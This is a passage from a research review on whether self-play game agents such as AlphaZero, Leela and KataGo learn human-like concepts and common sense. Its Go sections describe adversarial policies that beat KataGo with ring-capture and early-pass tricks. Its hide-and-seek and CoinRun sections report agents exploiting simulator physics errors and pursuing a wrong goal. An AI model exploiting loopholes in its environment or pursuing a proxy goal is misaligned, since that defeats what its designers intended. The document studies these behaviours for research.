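| Number of pawns on squares of the same colour as one's own bishop | Low even at its best |
| Number of pieces | Readable from the raw board, so uninformative |

Many concepts were hard to read from the network until about 32,000 steps into the million-step training run, when their scores began to climb quickly. Within the trained network, scores usually rose over the first ten layers and then levelled off. A second training run gave very similar results.

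A low score doesn't always mean the concept is missing. Pawn concepts scored lowest, perhaps because there are many pawns and the probe could use only a few activations. A Stockfish score such as "threats" also combines the threats themselves with the weight Stockfish gives each one, and AlphaZero may weigh them differently. Human programmers wrote Stockfish's formula, but McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that no grandmaster's judgement matches it exactly.

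Some of the probe's errors had a recognisable cause. Its worst errors for the overall evaluation included 12 positions that it rated as better for White than Stockfish did. In all 12, Black's queen could be taken. Stockfish searches to the end of an exchange before it applies its formula, so the formula doesn't need to allow for a capture that is about to happen. AlphaZero's network does need to allow for one, because AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange.

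McGrath and colleagues also tested how well human concepts predict AlphaZero's estimate of who will win. When they used only the difference between the two players' counts of each type of piece, the weights approached the values taught to beginners (1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook, 9 for a queen) by 128,000 training steps. When they used broader concepts, material mattered first, and king safety, threats and mobility became important later.

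Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, described a similar order before he saw these results. He examined games between versions of the program saved at 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 steps. The first version had a crude grasp of material, the second had a solid one, and the later versions improved mainly in king safety and in judging which attacks would work.

This is good evidence that self-play can produce concepts people use. But the game probably explains much of the agreement, because a player who doesn't value a queen above a pawn will lose. The order in which the network learns these concepts may have a similar explanation, since counting pieces helps a player before subtler judgements can.

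### Openings and human history

Openings leave more room for choice. McGrath and colleagues compared AlphaZero's first moves during training with recorded human games since the fifteenth century. They measured variety by entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of games, or the network's probability, for each first move. If all 20 legal moves are equally likely, H is 4.32 bits. If everyone plays the same move, it is 0.

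| Player | Entropy | Equivalent to choosing evenly among |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People, 1400–1800 | 0.33 bits | 1.3 moves |
| People, end of the twentieth century | 1.87 bits | 3.7 moves |
| AlphaZero, start of training | 4.32 bits | 20 moves |
| AlphaZero, end of training (average of three runs) | 2.86 bits | 7.3 moves |

People at first overwhelmingly preferred to advance the king's pawn two squares and gradually adopted alternatives, whereas AlphaZero started by trying every move and discarded most of them. AlphaZero's play changed quickly. Between 25,000 and 60,000 training steps, the share of four standard replies to the king's pawn opening rose from 20 to 80 per cent.

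The comparison is limited because the human figure for the years 1400–1800 rests on 135 games, mostly by relatively expert players, while AlphaZero's history includes its weak early play. AlphaZero's training games also contained deliberate randomness, which keeps some probability on every move, so the variety of its moves at the end of training may partly reflect the training method. Finally, the figures describe the network without search.

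Separate training runs also disagreed. In the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest openings, Black has two main replies that many experts now consider equally good. Four runs gave them these probabilities:

| Black's reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pawn to a6, the traditional choice | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |
| Knight to f6, the Berlin defence | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |

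Experts long considered the Berlin defence slightly worse, until Kramnik began playing it at the top level. A researcher who saw only the first run might conclude that self-play rediscovers traditional theory, and one who saw only the second might conclude that it anticipates modern theory. Across all four runs, the choice of reply seems to depend on chance during training. Each network is also more like a player who specialises in one reply than like experts as a group, who play both.

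### Why a readable concept may not be used

A probe finds a correlation, so the network may contain something that usually accompanies the concept instead of the concept itself. In the network-defence game, for example, a probe for "the target is about to fall" might succeed by reading how many rounds have passed. Testing the probe on new positions doesn't expose this if the number of rounds is also correlated with the target's fall in those positions.

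Even a concept that the network represents may have little influence on its moves. In AlphaZero, the imbalance score could be read from early layers but not from the last one, and it had almost no weight in predicting the network's estimate of who would win. The score may be a by-product, or an intermediate result that later layers turn into something else.

To find out whether a network uses a concept, researchers have to change something and see whether the output changes as predicted. Atrey and colleagues tested saliency maps this way by moving the bricks in Breakout. In chess, it is hard to change one concept alone. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that shields its own king from attack. Moving the queen to where the opponent can't capture it also puts the king in check.

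A causal intervention avoids this by changing the activations directly. But the altered activations may form a combination that no real position produces, in which case the network's response reveals little about normal play. One solution is to copy activations from a nearly identical real position.

### Testing for look-ahead in Leela

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues used this method to test whether Leela's network looks ahead to future moves. They removed the search, so the network chose each move in a single pass through its 15 layers. The network suits this kind of test because it keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares.

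They started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with one winning move and a known best continuation. They dropped those that a weaker network could solve, which might need only simple rules of thumb, and those that Leela failed. This left about 22,500. In one, White gives up a knight, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates with a rook. The test, called activation patching, works as follows:

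1. Make a small change to the position, such as adding or removing a piece. The change must greatly affect Leela's choice but hardly affect the weaker network's.
2. Run Leela on both positions and record the activations.
3. Run it again on the original position, but replace the activations for one square in one layer with those from the changed position.
4. Measure how far the probability of the correct move falls.
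5. Repeat for every square and layer.

If Leela looks ahead, the square where the rook will land two moves later should affect its choice of first move, before White has moved the knight. Replacing the tenth layer's activations for the third move's destination did lower the log odds of the correct first move, ln(p / (1 − p)), by an average of 1.88, which would reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The most influential of the other 61 squares, excluding the first move's destination and the square that had been changed, lowered the log odds by an average of 0.55, which would reduce 50 per cent to 37 per cent.

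Jenner and colleagues also found one way this information can reach the current decision. One component of the network often copies information from the destination of the third move to that of the first. When they set this single connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar values, the log odds fell by over 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent. In positions where Leela found a single best line, a probe could identify the third move with 92 per cent accuracy.

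The version of Leela in these tests received only the current position, while the original also receives earlier ones. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), which studies the same version, explains that omitting the earlier positions makes altered positions easier to create and doesn't weaken the network's play.

The finding applies to hard tactical puzzles, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. Their selection also favoured puzzles with sacrifices. In 83 per cent of the chosen puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, compared with 47 per cent of the original set. The effects were weaker in puzzles where the two squares differed.

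### Finding the right move and rejecting it

A network can find the right move by looking ahead and still play a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out, for each layer, which move Leela would choose if its calculation stopped there. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, which they call "forgotten puzzles", a middle layer had the solution but the final output was a different move.

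The researchers repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles and found the same signs of look-ahead, with somewhat smaller effects. In 87.3 per cent of the puzzles the winning line involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3 per cent Leela played a quiet move instead of the correct one. The network's estimate of who would win favoured the correct move in 97 per cent of cases.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play, which is sensible in most positions but wrong in the forgotten puzzles. When they steered the network against this tendency, it solved 71.7 per cent of those puzzles, so the tendency does affect which move the network plays. Finding a planning mechanism in a network is not enough to show that planning decides its moves.

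Chess players may recognise the pattern of seeing a sacrifice and rejecting it as too risky. It is not yet clear whether Leela resembles them in this way. Researchers could test this by giving people the same puzzles, asking which moves they considered, and checking whether they reject the sacrifices that Leela rejects.

### Planning in Sokoban, and a comparison with people

In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues reported that an agent plans ahead when it plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The agent had learned from rewards, without an opponent or a built-in search. By applying probes to its activations, the researchers could predict which way it would later push a box from each square. They could also make the agent follow a different route by changing the activations to represent that route. The agent solved more puzzles when it had extra time before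 its first move. Sandmann and colleagues cite this work and a 2026 study by Taufeeque and colleagues as evidence that game-playing networks can learn to plan.

An important similarity between these agents and human planners is that a representation of a later action helps determine the present one. The agents seem to arrive at that representation differently, though. A person usually works through one line of play at a time and can spend longer on a hard position. Leela's network has the same 15 layers for every position, and the Sokoban agent's plans seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time.

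People who look ahead also have to consider the opponent's reply. In Leela, the squares of that reply mattered much less than those of the network's own next move. Jenner and colleagues think this may be because the reply was usually obvious in their puzzles, so the result may not show a real difference between Leela and people.

Leela's training also encourages look-ahead for reasons unrelated to human thought. Like AlphaGo Zero, the network learns to predict which moves a search will favour, and those moves depend on what happens later in the game. McGrath and colleagues make the same point about AlphaZero's ability to represent mate threats. None of these studies compared a network's intermediate steps with those of people, so they provide evidence that the networks look ahead, but not that they plan as people do.

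### Features that nobody chose in advance

Probes can find only the concepts that researchers think to look for. Researchers can also break the activations down into many features, each active in only a few situations, and then ask people what those situations have in common. Monroe and colleagues did this with one of their Chessformer networks and obtained 8,192 features. Many matched familiar tactics such as forks, where one piece attacks two others, and pins, where a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one. These features were most active on the squares involved in the tactic.

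These features came from Maia-3, which learned from human games, so they are not evidence about self-play. Monroe and colleagues also trained a Chessformer called Leela-CF on games that Leela played against itself, but for that model they show only which squares the network connects. One component covered many kinds of piece movement early in the game and mainly king movement near the end. This adjustment makes sense because kings become more active in endgames, but it is a single example.

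Monroe and colleagues call their analysis preliminary. For this report's question, the most useful extension would be to break down Leela-CF's activations in the same way. Leela-CF and Maia-3 share a basic design, so finding features for forks and pins in both would suggest that networks learn them from the game itself. If only Maia-3 had them, human games would be the more likely source.

The labels need checking too. People named these features after looking at the positions that activated them most, much as Jaderberg and colleagues named clusters of clips in Capture the Flag. To check a "fork" feature, a researcher could count how often it is active when there is no fork, and suppress it to see whether the network starts missing forks.

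### Searching for concepts that people lack

Testing for a list of human concepts cannot reveal any concepts that are unique to a self-play program. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, developed a way to search for such concepts and tried to teach the ones they found to grandmasters. They represent each concept as a vector v, which is a direction in the network's activations.

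They began with positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was 75 rating points ahead, enough to score about 61 per cent against the other, so these positions were likely to involve ideas that AlphaZero had learned late. In each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with clearly worse lines. They then looked for a vector with few non-zero entries that satisfied

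v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the preferred line and of a worse one. Suppose one activation is higher throughout the preferred line, while another is higher at some steps and lower at others. A vector that gives weight only to the first meets the condition. They reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece.

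Many of these vectors describe a single position or an idea that people already know, so each had to pass two filters.

Schut and colleagues tested whether each concept could be taught to another network. They found other positions in which the same vector separated good lines from bad. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the full version in less than 20 per cent of these positions. They trained it on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they also trained the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, since any lessons from a stronger player might help. Students learned the concept faster from positions chosen to illustrate it than from random ones. Requiring a student that didn't already know the concept removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

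To test whether each concept was novel, they recorded the network's activations for positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, and found the main directions in which each set varied. They then tried to rebuild the concept's vector from each set of directions. A concept passed only if AlphaZero's directions rebuilt its vector more accurately than the human ones did, regardless of the number of directions used. This test removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts.

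The novelty filter measures what appears in recorded games, which is not quite the same as what people know. A grandmaster may understand an idea but rarely have the chance to play it. The filter also runs the human positions through AlphaZero's network, so it compares them as the program represents them.

### Teaching four grandmasters

Four grandmasters took part, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each studied three or four concepts that the others did not. They first tried about four puzzles per concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally tried new puzzles. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

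| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved. Results rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because whole-number changes with this mix of rises and falls imply a standard error of at least 0.3. With an error of 0.3, the true average gain could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles.

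The cause of the improvement is also uncertain. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two tests at random, but with so few puzzles, the second set could easily have been less difficult. Studying AlphaZero's lines may have encouraged the players to look for strange moves in general, although Schut and colleagues think this less likely with such experienced players. The study included a comparison with random positions for the AI student but not for the grandmasters. Adding one for the grandmasters would show whether they learned particular concepts or just became better at guessing what AlphaZero would play. Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept and call for a larger one.

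In one puzzle, for example, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn in front of the king, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened Black's king enough for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop several moves later, a sacrifice that would otherwise have lost. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a piece are both familiar ideas, but the players found the combination surprising, and one called a plan from the same concept "not natural". The grandmaster's score on this concept rose from zero out of four puzzles to two out of four.

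Schut and colleagues conjecture that people approach a position with expectations about which concepts matter. A player who has learned to count material and protect the king may never consider a plan that neglects both. AlphaZero formed its own links between positions and concepts, and it appears to give less weight to material and to switch more readily between the two sides of the board. Schut and colleagues also suggest that people often play to exploit an opponent's weaknesses or lack of time, while AlphaZero was trained to find the best move.

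If the conjecture is right, a probe could find the same concepts in AlphaZero as in a chess manual even though the program applies them in different positions. The study didn't test this directly. Researchers could ask experts which concepts matter in a position before they choose a move, then compare their answers with the concepts for which an intervention changes AlphaZero's choice. They should run this test with and without search. Leela's network often rejected sacrifices that it had already found, so some of the flexibility that Schut and colleagues saw in AlphaZero may come from its search.

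## Testing the agent in unfamiliar situations

Suppose an agent has trained on the counter game, always with 20 counters or fewer. It may have learned to leave a multiple of three, or it may have memorised 20 separate replies, one for each size of pile. Both policies make the same moves in games of this size, so they win equally often, agree with people equally often and look equally sensible, however many games we watch. Starting with a pile of 50 would show the difference, because someone who understands the game takes two counters to leave 48, while an agent with 20 memorised replies has none for a pile that size.

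### Building the test

1. Write down the general understanding that the agent may have, and a narrower rule that would explain its play just as well.
2. Find a situation where the two lead to different moves, and record in advance what a person with the understanding would do.
3. Change only the feature that separates them. The agent must be able to perceive the change, and the new situation must still have a good move.
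4. Make another change that shouldn't matter, such as the colour of the counters. If this disrupts the agent too, it may be reacting to novelty of any kind.
5. Give the same situations to people who have practised the original game, with the same information and the same goal.
6. Test both without further training, and count all the failures on each side.

One good move proves little, because a player who picks at random is right half the time when the pile isn't a multiple of three. Such a player has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten of these piles right in a row. Scores should also be compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Suppose people choose correctly 96 per cent of the time with small piles and 88 per cent with large ones, while the agent falls from 100 to 54 per cent. People have then lost 8 of their 46 points above guessing, or 17 per cent, while the agent has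 lost 46 of its 50, or 92 per cent.

Altering a game used to take a lot of programming. *PlayTrain* (Truong, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which a language model writes a small two-dimensional game as a single file and changes its physics, layout or appearance on request. One variant moves an arctic game to a jungle but keeps the rules, the kind of change step 4 calls for. People and agents can play the same file. In a demonstration, 20 people played eight games for 100 seconds each, and agents eventually reached the human average in six. The games were unaltered, so the demonstration didn't test how a trained agent copes with a change.

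### A coin that was always in the same place

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still got past the obstacles skilfully but often ignored the coin and ran to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

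"Get the coin" and "run to the end" had earned the same reward throughout training, so training did not favour the first over the second. Putting the coin elsewhere in a small share of the training levels made the failure much rarer. These agents had no opponent, but self-play has the same problem whenever two goals coincide in every training game. In the network-defence game, for example, the target always sits behind the two intermediate nodes. A defender that seems to protect the target may only have learned to protect whatever is in that position. Moving the target would test which of these it learned, provided the defender's input shows where the target is.

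Most people would pick up the coin wherever it was, partly because they know from other games that coins are worth having. In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues measured how much this sort of knowledge helps. They disguised the visual cues in a simple platform game with ladders, spikes and a key. Some versions replaced the pictures of objects with plain blocks, while others made things that behaved alike look different. People finished the original in about two minutes but took more than 20 to finish some of the disguised versions. Replacing the pictures with blocks made little difference to a reinforcement-learning agent, which had no outside knowledge of keys or spikes.

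People tend to do worse when only the appearance of things changes, while an agent trained with the reward in one place tends to do worse when the reward is moved. If a study makes only one of these changes, the choice can determine whether people or the agent look more flexible.

### Agents and children on the same tasks

The Animal-AI Environment tests physical common sense in a simulated arena, with tasks adapted from experiments on animals, such as finding food that has gone behind a wall. In 2022, Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues compared 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 agents on the same tasks. Most of the agents did far worse than the children on complicated tasks.

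The children and the agents did about equally well at basic navigation. The children were clearly better at taking detours, working out where food must be by ruling out other places, and keeping track of objects they could no longer see. Both groups did poorly when they had to use tools. The similar navigation scores make it harder to blame the agents' other failures on steering, the sort of obstacle Firestone warned about.

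The study is a good model for testing self-play agents, but it provides little evidence about self-play itself. Developers had trained the best-known of the agents tested for a 2019 competition, using methods other than self-play, and agents have improved a great deal since. The children had also spent years handling real objects, which is a reason not to attribute the gap to the learning method alone.

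### Forts, ramps and box surfing

OpenAI's hide-and-seek study is the best-known case of self-play leading to something like physical common sense. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2020) put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. The agents received the positions, speeds and sizes of whatever was in view as numbers, so they didn't have to interpret images.

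Each game lasted 240 time steps. The seekers couldn't move for the first 40 per cent, which gave the hiders time to prepare. After that, the hiders scored 1 at each step if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers scored the opposite. There was a penalty for going too far outside the play area, but no reward for touching a box or a ramp. The strategies developed in up to six stages:

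| Stage | Games played before it appeared | What the agents did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running and chasing | From early on | Hiders ran away and seekers chased them |
| Fort building | About 25 million | Hiders pushed boxes together or against walls and locked them |
| Ramp use | About 100 million | Seekers used ramps to jump into the forts |
| Ramp defence | About 110 million | Hiders dragged the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there |
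| Box surfing | About 380 million | Seekers climbed a locked ramp onto a box and rode the box to the fort |
| Surf defence | Later still | Hiders locked all the boxes before building |

A child would recognise the first four stages. The hiders also learned to share the work, often fetching one box each. Baker and colleagues expected ramp defence to be the last stage, since the seekers seemed to have no tools left.

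Box surfing works because the simulator lets an agent move by applying a force to itself, whether or not it is standing on the ground. If the agent grabs the box underneath it at the same time, the box moves too. People can't propel a box across a floor by standing on it and pulling at it. The agents also found other loopholes. Some hiders ran out of the play area with boxes as shields, and some agents exploited small errors in the simulated physics.

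Surfing works in the simulator, so it wasn't a mistake. A person who spent long enough there might learn it too. The agents learned surfing the same way they had learned to build forts, by keeping what won games. The forts look sensible because boxes in the simulator block movement and sight as real boxes do. We can't tell from the forts whether the agents understood barriers in general or had learned a routine for this game.

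The training conditions also affected how far the strategies developed. When the layouts varied less, fewer stages appeared, and sometimes the hiders ran away and carried boxes as shields. Someone who trained agents only on this simpler version might have concluded that self-play doesn't lead to construction.

Baker and colleagues then tried the agents on five new tasks with the same kinds of objects. They compared them with untrained networks and with agents that had first trained on a reward for reaching rarely visited situations:

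| New task | Agents trained on hide-and-seek |
| --- | --- |
| Watch six boxes go behind a wall, then predict how many went each way | Slightly worse than the agents rewarded for exploring |
| Lock a box, then return to the starting point | Slightly better than both comparisons |
| Lock four boxes in an order that has to be discovered | Slightly better than both |
| Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
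| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as an untrained network, but slightly slower to learn |

The last result is the most surprising, because the hiders had built shelters for themselves over hundreds of millions of games, and the new task mainly changed what the shelter had to protect. Someone who understood barricades should have had a head start. The first task tests whether agents keep track of hidden objects, and agents trained on hide-and-seek had no advantage there either over agents rewarded for exploring.

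These tests aren't decisive, because the researchers reset the network's final layer before each task and then trained the network further. An agent might have known how to build a shelter but lost the connection between that knowledge and its movements in the reset. Baker and colleagues similarly suspect that the agents could reuse some of what they had learned to notice, but that their skills were too entangled to carry over. The three better results also fall short of Shanahan and colleagues' standard because of the further training. The study had no human players, so there are no human results from the same simulator to compare with the agents' results.

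### A ring of stones in Go

The evidence is much clearer in Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest public Go program, which learned by self-play. They trained an adversarial policy, an opponent built only to find situations in which a particular agent fails. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

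The first adversary tricked KataGo into ending the game too early by passing, in a position that the computer scoring rules counted as a loss. It won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search. People would see this as a quirk of the scoring, much like the one that the exploiter found in Timbers and colleagues' study. Wang and colleagues blocked the trick and trained a second adversary, using about 14 per cent as much computing power as KataGo's own training had taken. Its plan also worked against KataGo without the block:

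| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None beyond the current one | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo against opponents trained to exploit it, but not enough to stop them from winning. The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than any person at 4,096 visits (search steps) per move. At 10 million visits, a single move can take more than an hour on a good home computer.

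In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group around some of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. A person would see the danger and save the group, but for most of the game KataGo typically estimates its winning chances at above 99 per cent. This estimate often collapses just one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the group.

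Wang and colleagues looked inside the network for the cause. They compared two positions that differed by one stone, so that the ring was complete in one and had a gap in the other. A few parts of the 26th layer responded very differently to the two positions, while the layers before it did not. This helps locate the problem but doesn't explain it.

The adversary loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Self-play struggles with this kind of loop in rock-paper-scissors, and here it turned up in a program far above human level.

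One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the adversary's plan by studying its games. Playing without computer help, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat almost anyone. Other people have since beaten several other Go programs in the same way.

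KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals practised with it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before. KataGo could detect when a group was in danger in the shapes that normally arise, so almost any sample of its ordinary games would have suggested that it could do so in general.

### Attempts to fix it

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's training games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions with these rings. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against a May 2023 version that examined only 32 positions per move. But after more training, the adversary began winning again with a slightly different ring.

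Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, repeated the attack on later versions. They also tried a more thorough defence, in which KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The table combines their results with the earlier one:

| Version of KataGo | New attack | Positions KataGo examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
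| May 2023, with extra ring positions | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, with more of them | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, with examples of both attacks above | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds against adversaries | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds against adversaries | Long ring | 512 | 81% |

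In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating an earlier position then stops it from taking a stone back. KataGo had trained with that rule, and its input marked the moves the rule forbids.

The third defence used a vision transformer, in case the usual network design caused the weakness. Tseng and colleagues trained one to professional level, but ring attacks beat it too. They now suspect that self-play is the cause. If an agent only plays opponents that judge positions the same way, its games may never expose the fact that its way of judging groups fails for rings. This is plausible but untested, since they didn't train a comparable program another way.

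The differences between the attacks are the most useful finding about KataGo's understanding. The new rings varied in size, position and the shape of the stones inside. People find these differences subtle and can handle all the rings about equally easily. KataGo learned to deal with the rings it had met and then lost to others. An amateur who counts the empty points around a group can apply the same method to any shape. KataGo seems to have learned a narrower method, at least for rings, and each defence widened it a little.

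The adversaries won less often against most of the defended versions, and attacking the strongest of them took more computing power. In *go lives*, Lantz interviews the Go teacher Nate Morse, who says that by August 2026 the most obvious forms of the attack no longer worked. Morse still thinks KataGo has many other weaknesses, most of them harder for people to understand. The old attacks also failed against the May 2023 version, so their failure now is weak evidence that the problem is gone. A proper test would train a new adversary against the current network.

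### Shin Jin-seo's wins over KataGo

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one. Morse told Lantz that the ring attack played no part in Shin's wins, so the result is not further evidence of the same weakness.

Shin also began each game with a large lead, about 18 points, because he had two stones on the board and KataGo received only half a point in compensation. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the second game, reports that Shin had five hours of thinking time, then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and couldn't compute during Shin's turns. Shin won the second game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5, keeping part of his lead in both. Morse also believes that KataGo was playing without the setting that makes it more aggressive in handicap games.

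These wins are still impressive, since Morse estimates that another leading program, FineArt, wins about 90 per cent of its casual games against professionals with the same handicap. But the series measures how large an advantage the best human player needs under those conditions, not whether KataGo misjudges shapes that an amateur would understand.

Shin won the second game with a plan that relied on knowing his opponent, information that KataGo didn't have. He chose a long, well-known opening sequence that fills a whole corner, which left KataGo less room to catch up. In Morse's view, KataGo played as if the complications would be hard for its opponent, but Shin had memorised the answers, partly by studying KataGo.

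### People fail in unfamiliar situations too

Shin lost the first game after KataGo played a very unusual third move. By Morse's account, Shin thought KataGo was trying to exploit him rather than play the best moves, so he defended too much, then attacked too much to make up for it. If one strange move can unsettle the best player in the world, it may seem unfair to fault a program for playing badly in strange positions. Morse makes a similar point about adversarial attacks, saying that anyone who looks for a strong player's mistakes will find some and that KataGo is "just a Go player".

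This is a good reason not to treat a single failure as proof that an agent lacks understanding. The way the researchers found the failure also matters, because Wang and colleagues' adversary played a huge number of games against a copy of KataGo that couldn't learn from its losses. No opponent could test Shin this way. The 97 per cent win rate measures how often KataGo loses to an opponent that has found the weakness, not how often it would go wrong in ordinary play.

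Tseng and colleagues partly address the objection by asking whether an agent can be made to lose through blunders that a person wouldn't make. The ring attack meets this standard because even amateurs can handle the positions, while losing a few points in a complicated opening does not. But this standard covers only the agent's failures. A fair study would also search for situations that defeat people but not the agent, such as some of Dubey and colleagues' disguised games, and report both sets.

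Researchers should look for weaknesses equally thoroughly in the agent and in human players. They could give a group of experts 50 recorded games by the agent and 50 by a person of similar strength, with six hours to prepare a plan against each. Game testers did something similar in Capture the Flag. If the experts' plans work much better against the agent, it is easier to exploit under conditions that a person could also face. No person matches a superhuman agent, so researchers would have to weaken it by reducing its search, and the result would apply only to that weaker version.

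Both players should also get a chance to learn from a failure. A person who loses a ring once can hear the explanation and watch for the next one, and Tseng and colleagues say that even novices are easy to teach. A trained network normally stays fixed during play, so the researchers should allow it some further training and report how much. They could let both players practise on one type of ring until they reliably save it, then count failures on rings of other shapes. Researchers have in effect already run the agent's half of this test with KataGo, which failed on the new shapes. Nobody seems to have run the human half as a controlled experiment.

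## Deciding what the likeness shows

Suppose a policy has done well in comparisons with human experts. It often chooses their moves, shares some of their mistakes and looks human to blind judges. To conclude from this that it has common sense, one needs an argument like the following:

1. In these situations, the policy acts as experts do.
2. Experts act that way because they have common sense.
3. Similar behaviour has similar causes.
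4. Therefore the policy has common sense.

Agreement scores and blind tests show whether the policy acts as experts do, but not why experts act that way or whether the policy does so for the same reason.

### Why experts act as they do

Whether common sense explains the experts' behaviour depends on what the term means. If it means expert wisdom, the premise is true almost by definition, and the conclusion is only that the policy follows what the profession regards as sound practice. If it means a general understanding that carries over to new situations, the premise is a claim about how engineers think, and it could be false because some may simply work through a checklist. The argument fails if it uses the first meaning in the premise and the second in the conclusion.

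Asking the engineers may not settle the matter. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, reviews evidence that people often make up reasons for what they have done. In experiments on "choice blindness", researchers let people choose between options, distract them, and then give them the option they turned down. Most people readily explain why they chose it. An engineer who says that scanning first is just common sense may also be making up a reason afterwards. Testing the engineers in unfamiliar situations, as one would test the policy, is more informative.

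### Whether similar behaviour has similar causes

In a false-belief task, the observer must predict where someone will look for an object that was moved while they were away. Shevlin and Halina (2019), in *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care*, discuss ToMnet, a neural network that passed such a task after training only on the behaviour of agents in a simple grid world. They say psychologists would describe this as reading behaviour, not attributing beliefs. A rule such as "agents go to the container where they saw the reward put" gives the right answer without reference to beliefs, even though the task seems to require understanding that someone holds a mistaken one.

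We routinely assume that when people behave alike, the causes are alike, and this usually works because we already know a lot about people. A person who passes a medical licensing exam can probably handle questions that weren't on it. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* warns that such tests can be reasonably valid for people but rest on assumptions that fail for AI systems, which may memorise answers or exploit shortcuts.

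Similar behaviour can still be evidence of similar causes. How strong it is depends on how likely the behaviour would be otherwise:

odds after = odds before × P(E | C) / P(E | R)

where E is the observed behaviour, C is the claim that the policy has the understanding in question, and R is a rival explanation. Take some made-up numbers for the network defender. Before looking at its play, a researcher puts the odds at 1 to 4 that it understands that the target matters most, as opposed to having learned to guard one fixed place. In the ordinary game, both explanations predict that it will harden the target, so seeing it do so leaves the odds at 1 to 4. The researcher then moves the target without retraining the defender. If a defender with the understanding would protect the new position 80 per cent of the time and one with the fixed habit 10 per cent of the time, seeing it do so multiplies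 the odds by 8, to 2 to 1.

Psychologists have made the same criticism of research on image recognition. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) describes an article in which Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues object that many researchers assume networks recognise objects as people do because the two are about equally accurate. Bowers and colleagues find the evidence for this remarkably weak and call for severe tests, which a claim would probably fail if it were false.

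### A game with few good strategies

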